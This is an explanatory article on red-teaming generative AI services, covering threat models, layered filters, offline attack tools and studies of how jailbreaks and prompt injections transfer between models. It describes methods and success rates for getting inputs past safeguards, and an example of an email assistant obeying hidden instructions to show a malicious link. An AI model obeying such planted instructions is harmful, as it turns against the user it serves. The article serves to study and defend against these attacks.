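# Offline attack tools in red-teaming generative AI services: how they work, when testing is permitted and how they are published

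## What red-teaming is and what it tests

Red-teaming is the practice of testing a system by acting as its adversary, to show its owner or the public where it fails. The US military named the practice during the Cold War, computer security specialists adopted it, and developers of generative AI now apply it to models that write text and make images. A tester of such a model tries to obtain what the provider's rules or the law forbid, such as instructions for a weapon or a sexual image of a real person. Some testers type directly into the live service, while others first prepare their inputs with offline attack tools, which are programs that run on the tester's own machine and send nothing to the service while the tester develops the attack. What testers can prove with such preparation depends on what they are testing, because a commercial image or text service includes much more than a model.

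### From the opposing force to the network intrusion

The term "red-teaming" comes from maps on which American planners draw friendly forces in blue and the enemy in red. According to a review of Micah Zenko's book on red teams (NDU Press, 2017), it means turning the map around to think like the enemy. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) dates the term's formal use to the 1960s, when the US military modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour.

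Playing the opposing side soon became a permanent job. In 1979 the US Army chose Fort Irwin, California, for its National Training Center, and the U.S. Army's *30 years of training excellence* counts the centre's permanent opposing force among its key innovations. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *All Together at Fort Irwin* (December 1989) describes that force, the 177th Armored Brigade, which wore Soviet-style uniforms, fought by Soviet doctrine as a motorized rifle regiment and rarely lost to visiting units. The Navy had taken a different approach since the early 1970s, using a team to look for ways the Soviet Union might put American missile submarines at risk. The team could pursue anything that physics and operations at sea allowed, and did not have to think like Soviet officers. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Defense Department, cites the programme as a success in its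 2003 review, *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities*.

In the 1970s the US government and its contractors had "tiger teams" try to break into time-sharing machines, computers that many users shared over communication lines. The teams nearly always got in. This work grew into penetration testing, which a glossary from the University at Albany (2019) defines as security testing in which authorised evaluators mimic real attacks to find ways around the security features of an application, system or network.

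Eligible Receiver, a US exercise of June 1997, brought the two traditions together. Martelle (2018), in *Eligible Receiver 97*, reconstructs it from declassified papers. A red team from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces trying to make Washington change its policies. It used off-the-shelf equipment and software that anyone could find on the internet. The scenario opened with attacks on power grids and emergency telephone lines in eight American cities, then moved on to the military's telephone, fax and computer networks. A further phase, little known before 2018, added physical attacks, including one in which role-players hijacked a ship. The attacks on civilian infrastructure were simulated, but the team did break into Defense Department networks. Keith Abernethy, the red team's chief targeting officer, said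 afterwards that the defenders were on the run by the third day and that his side had used only about 30% of what it could have. Abernethy was describing his own team's success, and much of the record is still secret.

Hackcurio's *They now know that the horse is out of the barn* recounts that senior officials had authorised the intrusion but much of the Defense Department knew nothing of it. The surprise was deliberate, as the Department of Defense's *Eligible Receiver 97-1*, a heavily redacted set of briefing slides, lists "no-notice" crisis planning among the objectives. According to the slides, the NSA had passed on 80% of its list of vulnerabilities to the agency that runs the department's networks and expected to compile the rest by August. In December 1998 the department set up its first joint command for defending computer networks, which later grew into US Cyber Command. Martelle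 traces the creation of that first command to the exercise.

### What counts as red-teaming

The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines a *red team* as a group "authorized and organized" to emulate an adversary's attack on an enterprise in order to improve the enterprise's security. The University at Albany's looser definition doesn't mention authorisation and covers any simulation of an adversary's decisions or behaviour, provided someone measures the results and uses them to improve the defence. Both definitions require a simulated adversary and a use for the findings, and practices that people confuse with red-teaming usually lack one or the other.

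Penetration testing is the practice closest to red-teaming. Feffer and colleagues distinguish the two by where they start. A red team models an adversary and maps the weaknesses that this adversary would see, while penetration testers try to break into a given system. For example, penetration testers, whose brief is narrower, might list the ways into a payroll server, whereas a red team would ask how a thief could get at the payroll, perhaps by telephoning a clerk, and whether anybody would notice.

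A benchmark is a fixed set of inputs with a fixed way of scoring the outputs, so that people can compare systems. It may contain hostile inputs, but no attacker adapts them to the system's responses. Millennium Challenge, a US war game held in 2002, had a similar shortfall. It was supposed to give the opposing force some free play, but the Defense Science Board concluded that the organisers had orchestrated events so tightly that free play was impossible, which made the game more a demonstration than an experiment.

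In a bug bounty, a system's owner offers money to anyone who reports a flaw within published rules. Because the owner pays per finding, hunters look for the flaws that pay best, and nobody has to cover the routes a particular attacker would take. A jailbreak is an input or technique that gets past a model's safeguards. Red teams can use jailbreaks too, but someone who posts one online for fun has shown that it worked at least once. The post seldom includes how often the jailbreak fails or what sort of attacker would need it, and the developer may learn of it at the same time as everyone else.

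### How AI developers widened the word

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, few people in AI knew about red-teaming unless they came from the military or cybersecurity. Less than a year later, DEF CON, a large hacker conference, hosted the biggest AI red-teaming exercise to date. A US executive order of October 2023 used the term eight times and defined AI red-teaming as a structured search for flaws, such as harmful or discriminatory outputs, often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers.

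The order is no longer in force, as *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes, but the shift in what red-teaming means has lasted. A network intruder succeeds by gaining access, while someone testing a generative model already has access as an ordinary user and succeeds when the model produces something it should not. The same paper describes this newer sense as purposefully provoking a model into undesired or incorrect responses, alongside the older concern with security.

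The pool of testers also grew. Feffer and colleagues looked at six exercises, most of them run by AI companies, and found teams of handpicked experts, crowds of paid workers or conference visitors, and language models that their developers used to attack language models. *Reality Check* (2025) uses "public red teaming" for exercises in which members of the public try out a system under controlled or challenge conditions. These testers were all invited, but many academic researchers and hobbyists work without an invitation. They open an account, or prepare an attack elsewhere, and publish what they find.

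The Defense Science Board called uninvited scrutiny of this kind "free red teaming". Its examples came from missile defence, where Theodore Postol, an MIT professor, had analysed photographic evidence of how Patriot missiles performed in the 1991 Gulf War. Under NIST's definition, such outsiders are not a red team because nobody authorised them, but AI researchers commonly use the term for them anyway. Whether they need the owner's consent depends on contract and law, whatever they are called.

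The broader term, "red-teaming", is also vaguer. Feffer and colleagues found no agreement on the scope, structure or assessment of AI red-teaming, and they argue that offering it as the answer to every safety concern verges on "security theater". *Organization Matters* (2025) likewise finds that the boundaries between red-teaming, algorithm auditing and content moderation have blurred. This vagueness affects testing in practice. When an exercise had a broad goal and a short time limit, some testers kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to elicit, and harder areas may have gone untested. A company that says it has red-teamed a model tells readers little unless it also says who the assumed attacker was, what the testers had access to and what they tested.

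### One request through a live service

A deployed service consists of a generative model and the filters, account rules and monitoring around it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a safety document from September 2026, describes these parts in enough detail to trace a single request through them, such as a request for a sexual picture of a celebrity.

Before the request reaches the image model, a language model checks it against OpenAI's policies, and the service refuses it if the check finds a violation. If the request passes, a monitor that OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model examines the text together with any pictures the user has uploaded, since an innocent photograph and an innocent-sounding instruction can produce a malicious edit when combined.

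The image model generates the picture only after that. Its training is also a loose safeguard, because OpenAI filtered the training data to reduce explicit material, which should make some pictures harder for the model to produce. The monitor then examines the finished picture, and the user sees it only if it passes.

Enforcement continues after a request ends. For biological misuse, the case the card describes most fully, automated systems and human reviewers look for continuing patterns, and OpenAI suspends some of the accounts involved. A tester who sends hundreds of forbidden requests can look much like a misuser to a reviewer.

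A text service can have the same sequence of input filter, model, output filter and account monitoring, but the model that reads the request also writes the answer, so its training to refuse is a further safeguard between the filters.

Developers change these layers between releases. The April 2026 card for OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes safety classifiers at the first check, while the later card describes a language model there. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* index already lists a card for version 2.6. A finding about a service therefore applies to a particular version on a particular date, and it may stop being true even if the image model does not change.

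### What the tester can reach

The Defense Science Board remarked that a red team's access to its target can be a "control variable" that the organiser sets deliberately. The Navy's submarine team saw the details of the programme it was attacking. The US missile defence agency, by contrast, kept one team of British citizens who worked from unclassified and foreign sources and had no contact with the programme. In another of the agency's projects, small groups of young officers and civilians with recent engineering degrees received no classified information about the defence system and built countermeasures with commercial software and standard machine tools. Several of these countermeasures went on to flight tests, which shows that an attacker with little access can still be capable.

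The most access a tester can have to a generative model is full access to its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The tester can then run the model on a private machine, inspect its internal values, leave out any filter and try as many inputs as time and hardware allow. A developer's own staff can work this way, and so can anyone who downloads an open-weight model. Feffer and colleagues found that exercises in which language models red-team themselves usually require full access to the weights.

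Testers who can access only some of a system's components get a partial view of it. For example, a company may keep its image model secret but build it around a publicly downloadable text encoder, the component that turns a prompt into numbers. Feffer and colleagues report that invited experts sometimes get a version of a model without its safety guardrails. This lets the experts learn what the model would produce if the filters failed.

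A tester who has only the public interface sends a prompt and receives an image, text or a refusal. It may be unclear which layer caused a refusal, and the provider can log every attempt. Security testers call this black-box testing, as distinct from grey-box testing, where the tester has partial access to the system's internals, and white-box testing, where the tester has full access.

The user of an offline attack tool has full access to a stand-in, a local model or component that replaces the service during preparation, but can reach the service itself only through its public interface. An attack that succeeds on the local machine has therefore succeeded only against the stand-in.

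### Why a test of the model is not a test of the service

To test ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI designed prompts to produce images that violate its policies and ran them through the whole service. In the sexual category, with one of the two models tested, 10.4% of the prompts led to a safe image, the safeguards blocked 89.1%, and 0.52% led to a violating image that reached the user.

A tester who gave the same prompts to the bare model would face none of the service's blocks. OpenAI does not report how many of the blocked requests would have produced a violating picture, so the bare model could fail on anything up to nearly nine in ten prompts, while the service let through about one attempt in 190. Both results would be correct, because one test covers only the model and the other covers the whole service.

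OpenAI does not give the number of prompts behind the 0.52%, but the smallest set that fits all the percentages in the category is 193 prompts, and in a set of that size 0.52% would be a single image. OpenAI also warns that its automated labels may contain errors. The prompts came from a fixed set, so the exercise was closer to a benchmark than to red-teaming. An adversary who adjusted to each refusal might have got more images through.

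The gap between the model's failure rate and the service's also depends on the kind of content, so no fixed factor converts one into the other. For violence and gore, the same service showed a violating image about as rarely, for 0.64% of the prompts, but it blocked only 16.3% and returned a safe image for 83.1%. The bare model could therefore have failed on at most about 17% of those prompts.

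## Setting up a test from the attacker's position

The number of forbidden images an adversary could get out of a service depends on who the adversary is. A bored user with a free account will probably give up after a few refusals, while a criminal group might hire engineers and keep going for months. Testers who want realistic results therefore decide whom to imitate before they choose an attack. They write this down as a threat model, which covers the assumed attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget, and what counts as success.

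Each entry narrows the choice of tests. Suppose the attacker wants to humiliate a former colleague. A picture works only if other people recognise the victim, so a nude image of a stranger would be useless to the attacker even though it breaks the provider's rules. If the attacker can't get hold of the model's weights, testers should leave out any attack that needs them, unless the attacker could run it on a substitute model on their own computer. The budget covers time, money, computing power and the number of accounts the attacker is willing to lose. Testers use the success condition to decide when to stop, since an attack that yields one picture a week might be enough for a stalker but useless to a propaganda office.

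Feffer and colleagues' list of questions for red teams includes whether the testers' resources realistically match the adversary's. Testers with one afternoon will miss attacks that an adversary could find in a month. Privileged access causes the opposite problem, because testers will find attacks that no outsider could carry out. A developer may still want to fix those, but they don't show what the assumed attacker can do.

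### Microsoft's scheme for describing a threat

Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had conducted more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) explains the five-part scheme the team uses to describe what it tests and finds: the system under test; the actor whom the testers imitate; the tactics, techniques and procedures they use; the weakness that lets the attack work; and the impact. "Tactics, techniques and procedures" is a security term for the stages of an attack, the methods used at each stage and the exact steps.

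One example is an assistant that summarises a user's emails. The actor is a scammer who sends the user an email containing hidden instructions. The assistant follows them and shows the user a malicious link. The weakness is that language models often fail to distinguish their operator's instructions from the text they are processing. The impact depends on the link, which might install malware or steal data. The scammer needs only the victim's email address, not an account with the assistant, so a test that started from the assistant's chat window would miss this attack.

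Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting with impact, although it comes last in the scheme. Testers first decide which harm would matter and then work backwards to the ways an adversary could cause it. Testers who start from a favourite technique are less likely to find anything that matters outside the laboratory.

Testers can base this choice partly on what the system can do and where people use it. A small model that can't read a certain encoding can't follow a harmful instruction written in it, so testing for that would waste time. When the team tested Microsoft's Phi-3 language models, the larger ones were generally better at following instructions, which may also make them easier to jailbreak. The same model poses far more risk when summarising patient records than when helping someone write fiction.

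### Whole systems and simple attacks

Microsoft's team often attacks the finished product as well as the model inside it, since a product can have flaws unrelated to the model. In one operation, the testers found that a video-processing service used an outdated version of a common media component. An attacker could have uploaded a specially made video file to reach the service's internal resources. In another operation, the testers combined several weaknesses to extract private user data, using inputs they wrote by hand.

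The team also prefers simple techniques. Much academic work on attacking models uses gradients, which measure how small changes to an input would change the model's output. Programs can use gradients to improve an attack step by step, but this takes a lot of computing power and usually full access to the model, which most commercial services don't give. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that basic techniques often work just as well and sometimes better. One model that accepted text and pictures usually refused harmful requests typed as text, but often complied when the same kind of request was in a picture.

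Their explanation is that no system is perfectly secure, so defenders try to make an attack cost more than it is worth to the attacker. Most models are currently easy to jailbreak, so real attackers have little reason to use an expensive method. Microsoft made its Phi-3 models harder to attack by alternating rounds of red-teaming and repair.

This is a reason not to treat offline attack tools as the typical threat, at least when they need gradients and a powerful computer. However, the argument depends on how much effort and computing power an attack takes, which changes over time. An amateur may be able to run a published tool in an evening, even if experts needed months to develop it. Attackers also have more reason to use demanding methods once a developer has blocked the easier ones.

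The advice also rests on limited evidence about real attackers. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese and colleagues, 2022), which examined 100 web pages that had got past a machine-learning phishing detector and looked like possible deliberate evasions. The attackers had relied on simple visual edits and knowledge of phishing. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that handmade jailbreaks circulate much more widely on online forums than machine-optimised ones. But attacks on a phishing detector may differ from attacks on a generative model, and a well-organised group has little reason to post its best methods on a forum. Neither piece of evidence compares red-team attacks with the misuse that providers of generative services have recorded, which would be a more direct check.

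### Choosing and briefing outside testers

OpenAI has brought in outside experts to test its major models since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company prepares these tests. OpenAI's own staff usually set the first priorities, because they have seen the early test results and know what the model is likely to be good at. Ideally they give each area of testing a starting hypothesis that answers "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?"

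For cybersecurity, testers might ask where the model makes an attack faster, cheaper or possible for someone with less expertise. They can easily forget that this means comparing the attack with what the attacker could do without the model. A model that explains something any search engine would find gives the attacker very little help, even if its answer breaks the rules.

A company then chooses testers based on the hypotheses. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act autonomously and seek power. For DALL-E 3, it focused more on misleading images and biased depictions of people. A company also has to choose which version to give the testers. Testing the released product is the most realistic option, but by then the public is already using it.

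Testers receive a description of the model and, where relevant, its safeguards, along with the priority risks and directions for recording what they find. OpenAI often leaves the testing instructions open-ended when looking for unknown risks, but may specify the threat model and the format of the results when checking a known one. A programming interface lets testers automate their attempts, while the consumer product comes closest to ordinary use. A tester who has read a description of the safeguards knows more than most attackers, so a report should include what the testers were told.

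After red-teaming, OpenAI turns some findings into repeatable tests. DALL-E 2 red-teamers found a type of wording that got past its defences against sexual images, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before deployment. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI used GPT-4 to generate many more prompts from the testers' prompts. A classifier then checked whether the language model in front of the image generator refused the bad requests or rewrote them sufficiently.

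Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that smaller organisations may not be able to afford this kind of testing at scale. Early access can also give outside testers an unfair advantage in research or business, and reading harmful material all day can hurt them. As models improve, testers need more expertise to judge whether an answer is dangerous. Microsoft's team finds language models adequate for recognising explicit sexual content but relies on human specialists to judge answers in fields such as medicine and weapons.

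Automated red-teaming has advanced since OpenAI published its account. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to attack other models. In its developers' tests, it had a higher average success rate than human red-teamers. This makes testing cheaper, but people still have to decide which attacker the model should simulate.

### One finding and three attackers

Even when testers know how often an attack works, they need the threat model to judge how much the finding matters.

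Suppose an image service suspends an account after 20 blocked requests. Testers prepare an input on their own machine and try it on the live service. The input produces a prohibited picture of a real person in 2% of attempts, and the service blocks the rest. The table compares what this finding means for three people or groups who might use the service.

| | Curious user | Persistent evader | Well-resourced group |
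|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A funny picture of a celebrity, within the rules | One degrading picture of a former colleague | 10,000 faked photographs of politicians |
| Knowledge | Ordinary use of the service | Can find and run a published attack tool | Employs engineers |
| Access | One account | Two accounts and a home computer | Many accounts, rented servers and an open-weight image model |
| Budget | Ten minutes | Two weekends | Six months and a payroll |
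| Success | A picture worth sharing | One recognisable picture | 10,000 usable pictures at a lower cost than elsewhere |
| Tests that fit | Ordinary requests, repeated many times | Known jailbreaks and prepared inputs, up to 40 blocked requests | Automated attempts across many accounts, with a cost comparison |
| Meaning of the 2% finding | None, because this user never sends such an input | About a 55% chance of success | About 24,500 suspended accounts |

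The evader can have 40 requests blocked, 20 on each account. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all 40 fail is 0.98^40, or about 45%. The evader therefore has about a 55% chance of getting the one picture they want, which is a serious problem for the former colleague.

The group needs 10,000 pictures. At a success rate of 2%, the service would block an average of 49 requests for each picture, or 490,000 in total. At 20 blocked requests per account, the group would lose about 24,500 accounts. The group is the most capable attacker in the table, but it has the least use for this attack because it already has an open-weight model that it can run without any filters and would almost certainly use that instead.

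In this example, the service could reduce the evader's chance of success without changing the model. If it suspended accounts after five blocked requests instead of 20, the evader would have only ten attempts and the chance would fall to about 18%. But if someone improved the attack until it worked half the time, the group would lose only about 500 accounts and might become interested in using it.

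A different finding could matter only to the curious user. Suppose an ordinary request for a holiday picture produces nudity once in 10,000 times. Neither attacker would use a request that works so rarely. But if people make a million such requests a day, about 100 will produce a sexual image that the user didn't ask for.

### When an exercise reassures without informing

Outsiders can reason like this about a real exercise only if they know its threat model. The six exercises that Feffer and colleagues compared covered Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the models tested at DEF CON. Their purposes ranged from investigating national security risks to finding "harmful" behaviour of any kind. Some early work called red-teaming was open-ended exploration of what a model could do. The settings also differed, with crowdsourced testers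 spending roughly 30 to 50 minutes on a task and two of the other exercises running for six or seven months before release.

All six exercises found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. The tests may still have been useful, because developers may have fixed what the testers found, but outsiders often couldn't tell whether they had. Only half of the exercises produced published examples of specific harmful behaviour, none came with a full account of its costs, and developers often left out the details of their fixes. Feffer and colleagues also suspect that an internal team may never recommend blocking a release, because it has a conflict of interest, and that an external team that would recommend it often has no power to enforce it.

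This is why they use the term "security theater", meaning a display of security that reassures people, particularly regulators, more than it protects them. They accept that companies may use red-teaming effectively internally, and they note that in all six cases it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Their criticism is therefore stronger against vague public claims than against the practice itself.

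Feffer and colleagues surveyed 104 research papers and found no agreement about what an adversary can do. Some papers assume an attacker who can only type prompts, while others assume one who can tamper with the training data, pay for heavy computation or run a second copy of the model without its safety training. A successful attack means something different in each case, and Feffer and colleagues suggest that researchers state and defend their assumptions about the attacker.

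The papers also differ over what the attacker has to achieve. Of the 104 papers, 69 covered only risks where people can reasonably disagree about the harm, such as hate speech or pictures with blood in them. Only 19 were limited to risks that Feffer and colleagues consider unacceptable in any context, such as leaks of private information. In a test of an image service, two honest judges could therefore disagree about whether a gory picture counts as a successful attack.

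### Harm without an attacker

The developer usually decides which harms go into the threat model. In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) ask whose interests red-teaming protects and who gets to define a failure. They interviewed 26 practitioners and participants and observed three public events. They argue that members of the public at such events can only evaluate a system that a company has already built, and have little say in what it builds. One student who took part at DEF CON saw value in opening up the evaluation, but worried that the companies were "just harvesting data" from communities.

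Their interviewees also disagreed about how red-teaming relates to ordinary users. One industry practitioner disliked calling content tests red-teaming because "it does cast our users as the adversary". Another interviewee, an expert in auditing algorithms, objected that people trying to break a product aren't doing what its users do every day. If an image model draws every nurse as a white woman, how much harm it does depends on how many people ask it for nurses. Testers can't learn that by attacking the model before release, so this expert wanted a second stage of research with real users afterwards. The 2% in the invented example also doesn't measure how often ordinary users see a prohibited picture.

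Microsoft's team has a partial answer, because the actor in its scheme doesn't have to be hostile. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when a user triggers it by accident than when someone works to obtain it. The team has tested how chatbots respond to people who are grieving or thinking of harming themselves. To look for gender bias, it wrote prompts about people at work without mentioning their gender, sent each prompt to an image generator 50 times and labelled the results by hand. OpenAI's testers also found a failure that needed no attacker, in which GPT-4o's voice mode unintentionally imitated the user's voice.

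Public exercises can widen the search further. Singh and colleagues describe Adversarial Nibbler, a challenge launched in 2023, in which people looked for innocent-looking prompts that made image models produce nudity or racist stereotypes. According to *Reality Check*, the public may also notice uses that experts hadn't anticipated, and failures in particular languages or cultures. However, *Organization Matters* lists limited collaboration among domain experts, red-teamers and users as an unresolved problem.

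Some of the practitioners whom Singh and colleagues interviewed defended the attacker's view, within limits. One said her company relied on red-teaming because it didn't have very good evaluations for generative models, and she considered red-teaming one of the most faithful tests available. A security specialist thought much of what is now called red-teaming was routine checking that developers should do before release anyway, and wanted to keep red teams for problems nobody had considered. A third compared red-teaming to a rapid COVID-19 test, in which a positive result very likely means you have the disease but a negative one doesn't show that you are free of it.

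## How an attack is prepared without the live service

The persistent evader in the invented example could have 40 requests blocked before losing both accounts. A tester or attacker working under such a limit has a reason to save live requests for inputs that already look promising and to do everything else on a machine the provider can't monitor. How much of the work can be done offline depends on what the attack tool needs from its target.

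### What a tool needs from its target

Researchers usually sort attacks into black-box, grey-box and white-box, but disagree on what the labels mean. *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey of safety in image models, uses "grey-box" for an attacker who can see the unfinished images a model produces before the final one. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses it for an attacker who knows part of a model's design. "Black-box" also doesn't show how many requests a tool needs, since it covers both a tool that sends the service 10,000 requests and one that sends nothing until the last step. It is more useful to ask whether a tool depends on repeated answers from the target, on the target's weights, on a component the target probably shares with open models, or only on a stored set of inputs.

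Tools that need repeated answers from the live service are hardly offline. A program on the tester's machine writes variations of a prompt and records the results, but it learns only from the service's answers. Cao, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Systems by Rule-based Preference Modeling*, distinguish three things an image service can do with a request: refuse it, return a harmless picture or return a prohibited one. These responses give the program little to learn from, but each success is against the real service with all its filters. The tool stops working when the provider suspends the account or limits the rate of requests. If the provider changes the service during testing, what the program has learned may no longer apply.

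A tester who has the target model's weights can do nearly all the work locally. If a company has built its service on an open-weight model, the tester only has to check whether the finished input also gets past any safeguards the company has added. When the provider keeps the weights secret, as most commercial providers do, an outsider can run the same tool only on a substitute model, and the result may not work on the target.

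Some tools need only one shared component, such as a text encoder. Some widely used text encoders are free to download, so a tester can study how one represents a prompt without having the image model. Ring-A-Bell, a tool from 2023, prepares its prompts this way. The tester then has to use the live service to find out whether its image model produces the content and whether its filters let it through. The preparation may be worthless if the service uses a different encoder, and the tester often can't check this beforehand because the provider doesn't have to disclose which one it uses.

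A tester with a stored set of prompts needs nothing from the target until the test begins. The tester then sends each prompt to the service, perhaps several times to average out random variation, and a judge labels the results. This takes little effort, but it has the limits of any benchmark, and the prompts become dated. The categories also overlap, since someone may have prepared the stored prompts using the weights of a stand-in model.

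### Why an input can work on a system it has never met

The simplest explanation for why an attack prepared on one image model works on another is that the two share a text encoder. *Survey of Video Diffusion Models* (2025) lists DALL-E 2, Stable Diffusion and several other image models that use encoders based on CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. Two image models with the same encoder receive the same numbers for the same prompt, so if the encoder links an innocent-looking phrase with a forbidden subject, it passes that link to both.

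*Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) describes a defence that alters the CLIP encoder so that an image model stops drawing a chosen subject. The altered encoder also worked in FLUX, an image model with a different design, without further training, and did about as well as methods that had to retrain FLUX itself. This suggests that an attack on the encoder could plausibly transfer between models too. However, another safeguard of the same type had only a limited effect on FLUX, so a shared encoder doesn't guarantee transfer.

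Image models also rely less on CLIP than they used to. According to *Generative Models* (2026), early versions of Stable Diffusion used CLIP alone, while Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 combine it with T5, a language model that supplies the finer detail of the prompt. Some newer video models use language models that can also process pictures. A tester who prepares a prompt with CLIP alone therefore controls a smaller part of what these models receive.

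Models that share no component can still resemble each other, because their developers train them on much of the same material. Angell, Brinkmann and He measured this resemblance in 20 open-weight language models in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (2025). They gave every model the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded its internal numbers after it had read each one. For each model, they then paired every prompt with the 100 others that the model represented most similarly. The similarity of two models is the number of pairs found in both, divided by the number found in at least one. If two models agree on 50 of the 100 pairs for every prompt, their similarity is 50/150, or about 0.33. In the study, values above 0.5 were rare.

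They then ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on each model, ten times each. They defined a prompt's strength as the judge's average score for the ten answers, and tested how well its strength on one model predicted whether it would succeed on another. Across the 380 pairs they compared, strength never predicted success poorly when the two models were very similar, though it sometimes predicted well between dissimilar models too. This result concerns which prompts will carry over, not how many, and the experiment doesn't isolate training data as the cause of the similarity. But when Angell and colleagues made a stand-in more similar to its target, more jailbreaks carried over, so similarity seems to be a cause of transfer.

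The third explanation concerns safeguards inside the model. Developers sometimes edit an image model so that it no longer draws a particular subject, which researchers call concept erasure. The edit may stop ordinary prompts from producing the subject without removing the model's ability to draw it. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using harmless objects and art styles as the subjects to erase. After one of the methods, a classifier found the subject in 4.4% of the pictures made from plain prompts and in 71.2% of those made from inputs the researchers had optimised against the edited model.

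Another method stayed at 0.6% in both tests, but it damaged the rest of the model. The classifier recognised unrelated subjects in only 52.2% of its pictures, compared with 75.0% for the method that had failed the probe. A developer who wants a useful product therefore has a reason to choose the weaker edit. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) tested erasure by slightly retraining the edited models, and the subjects often came back in convincing detail. Both experiments needed the model's weights. They show that the subject was still in the model, which an outside attack would rely on, but they do not show that a prompt prepared elsewhere would make the model produce it.

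### How often inputs carry over

Early results, from models that developers have since replaced, made transfer look easy. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2023 in which prompts prepared on two open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, succeeded more than 45% of the time on GPT-4 and Claude 1 and more than 85% of the time on GPT-3.5. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* reports that pictures prepared on open components misled Google's chatbot Bard in 22% of cases, though the aim was only to make it describe the pictures wrongly.

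The most detailed recent figures come from attacks on AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email or a web browser. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which participants hid instructions in material that an agent would read. A successful attack had to make the agent do something harmful, usually without the user noticing, so the competition didn't test whether models would produce prohibited content. Afterwards, the organisers ran 2,679 attacks that had each succeeded against at least one model on a set of 15 models.

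The share of attacks that worked ranged from 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model. Even the 2.5%, about 67 attacks, overstates how well attacks transfer from other models, because the set included 44 attacks found on Opus itself. At least half of those 44 worked again, so the success rate for attacks from other models was below 2%.

The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, but none of the attacks found on Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack has to exploit a more basic weakness to beat a robust model, while simpler tricks are enough for a vulnerable one. This is a problem for offline preparation, because an outsider usually prepares attacks on an open-weight stand-in and then tries them on a commercial service that may be better defended. Attacks may also have transferred better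 in the competition than they otherwise would, because participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports more alarming results from an earlier competition. Its organisers replayed 4,700 stored attacks on 19 models, two of which had not taken part. Within 10 to 100 attempts per scenario, most models broke their rules in nearly all of the 44 scenarios. The results differ partly because a scenario counted as broken after a single success. If each attack worked only 5% of the time, 100 independent attempts would still have a more than 99% chance of breaking it. The replay also showed that related models, such as two versions of Claude, had similar weaknesses. An open model from the target's developer may therefore be a better stand-in for the target than a stronger model from elsewhere.

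Transfer rates from different papers are also hard to compare because they depend on which prompts are included in the total. Cai and colleagues prepared prompts on three large language models and tried them on six very small ones. They counted a transfer when a prompt worked on both models, then divided by all the prompts they had tried, including those that had failed on the large model. If half of the prompts work on the large model and half of those also work on the small one, this method gives a transfer rate of 25%. Dividing only by the prompts that worked on the large model gives 50%.

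Wording that suits one image model often suits another, though some of the clearest recent measurements of this use harmless prompts. In *ConceptMix++* (2025), researchers reworded prompts until Stable Diffusion 3.5 followed them better, then gave them to DALL-E 3. The new wording achieved about 85% of the improvement from tuning the prompts on DALL-E 3 directly. Prompts tuned on DALL-E 3 carried over less well to the other models. In *PromptEvolver* (2026), prompts refined on one FLUX model to recreate a given picture kept their advantage on two versions of Stable Diffusion. Neither experiment tested whether a reworded prompt could get a forbidden subject past a filter.

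*T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025) put a keyword filter in front of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and sent it a stored set of risky prompts. Only 2% led to a risky picture. Rewriting the prompts with five different attack methods raised that share to between 10% and 64%, depending on the method. Stable Diffusion 1.4 dates from 2022, and a keyword filter is about the weakest input filter a service could have, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to a prediction for a current commercial service.

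Some current services let through published requests that nobody has rewritten. As a baseline, *TYPO* (2026) sent harmful requests from two public collections to four commercial image models. None succeeded on GPT-Image-2, but 9% to 10% did on Qwen-Image-2, 12% to 15% on Nano Banana Pro and 29% to 34% on Seedream 5.0 Lite. A tester who had tried them on only one of these services would therefore have learned little about the others.

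### Why a prepared input fails

An input that works on a stand-in can still fail on the live service if the service has a filter that the stand-in lacked. Cao and colleagues note that outsiders often don't know whether a commercial image service filters the prompt, filters the picture or has changed the model itself, because the provider exposes only the combined result. Even an ordinary filter can make a large difference. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, Llama Guard 2, reading only the prompts, caught 71.6% of those that one attack method had prepared against a Llama model with no filter.

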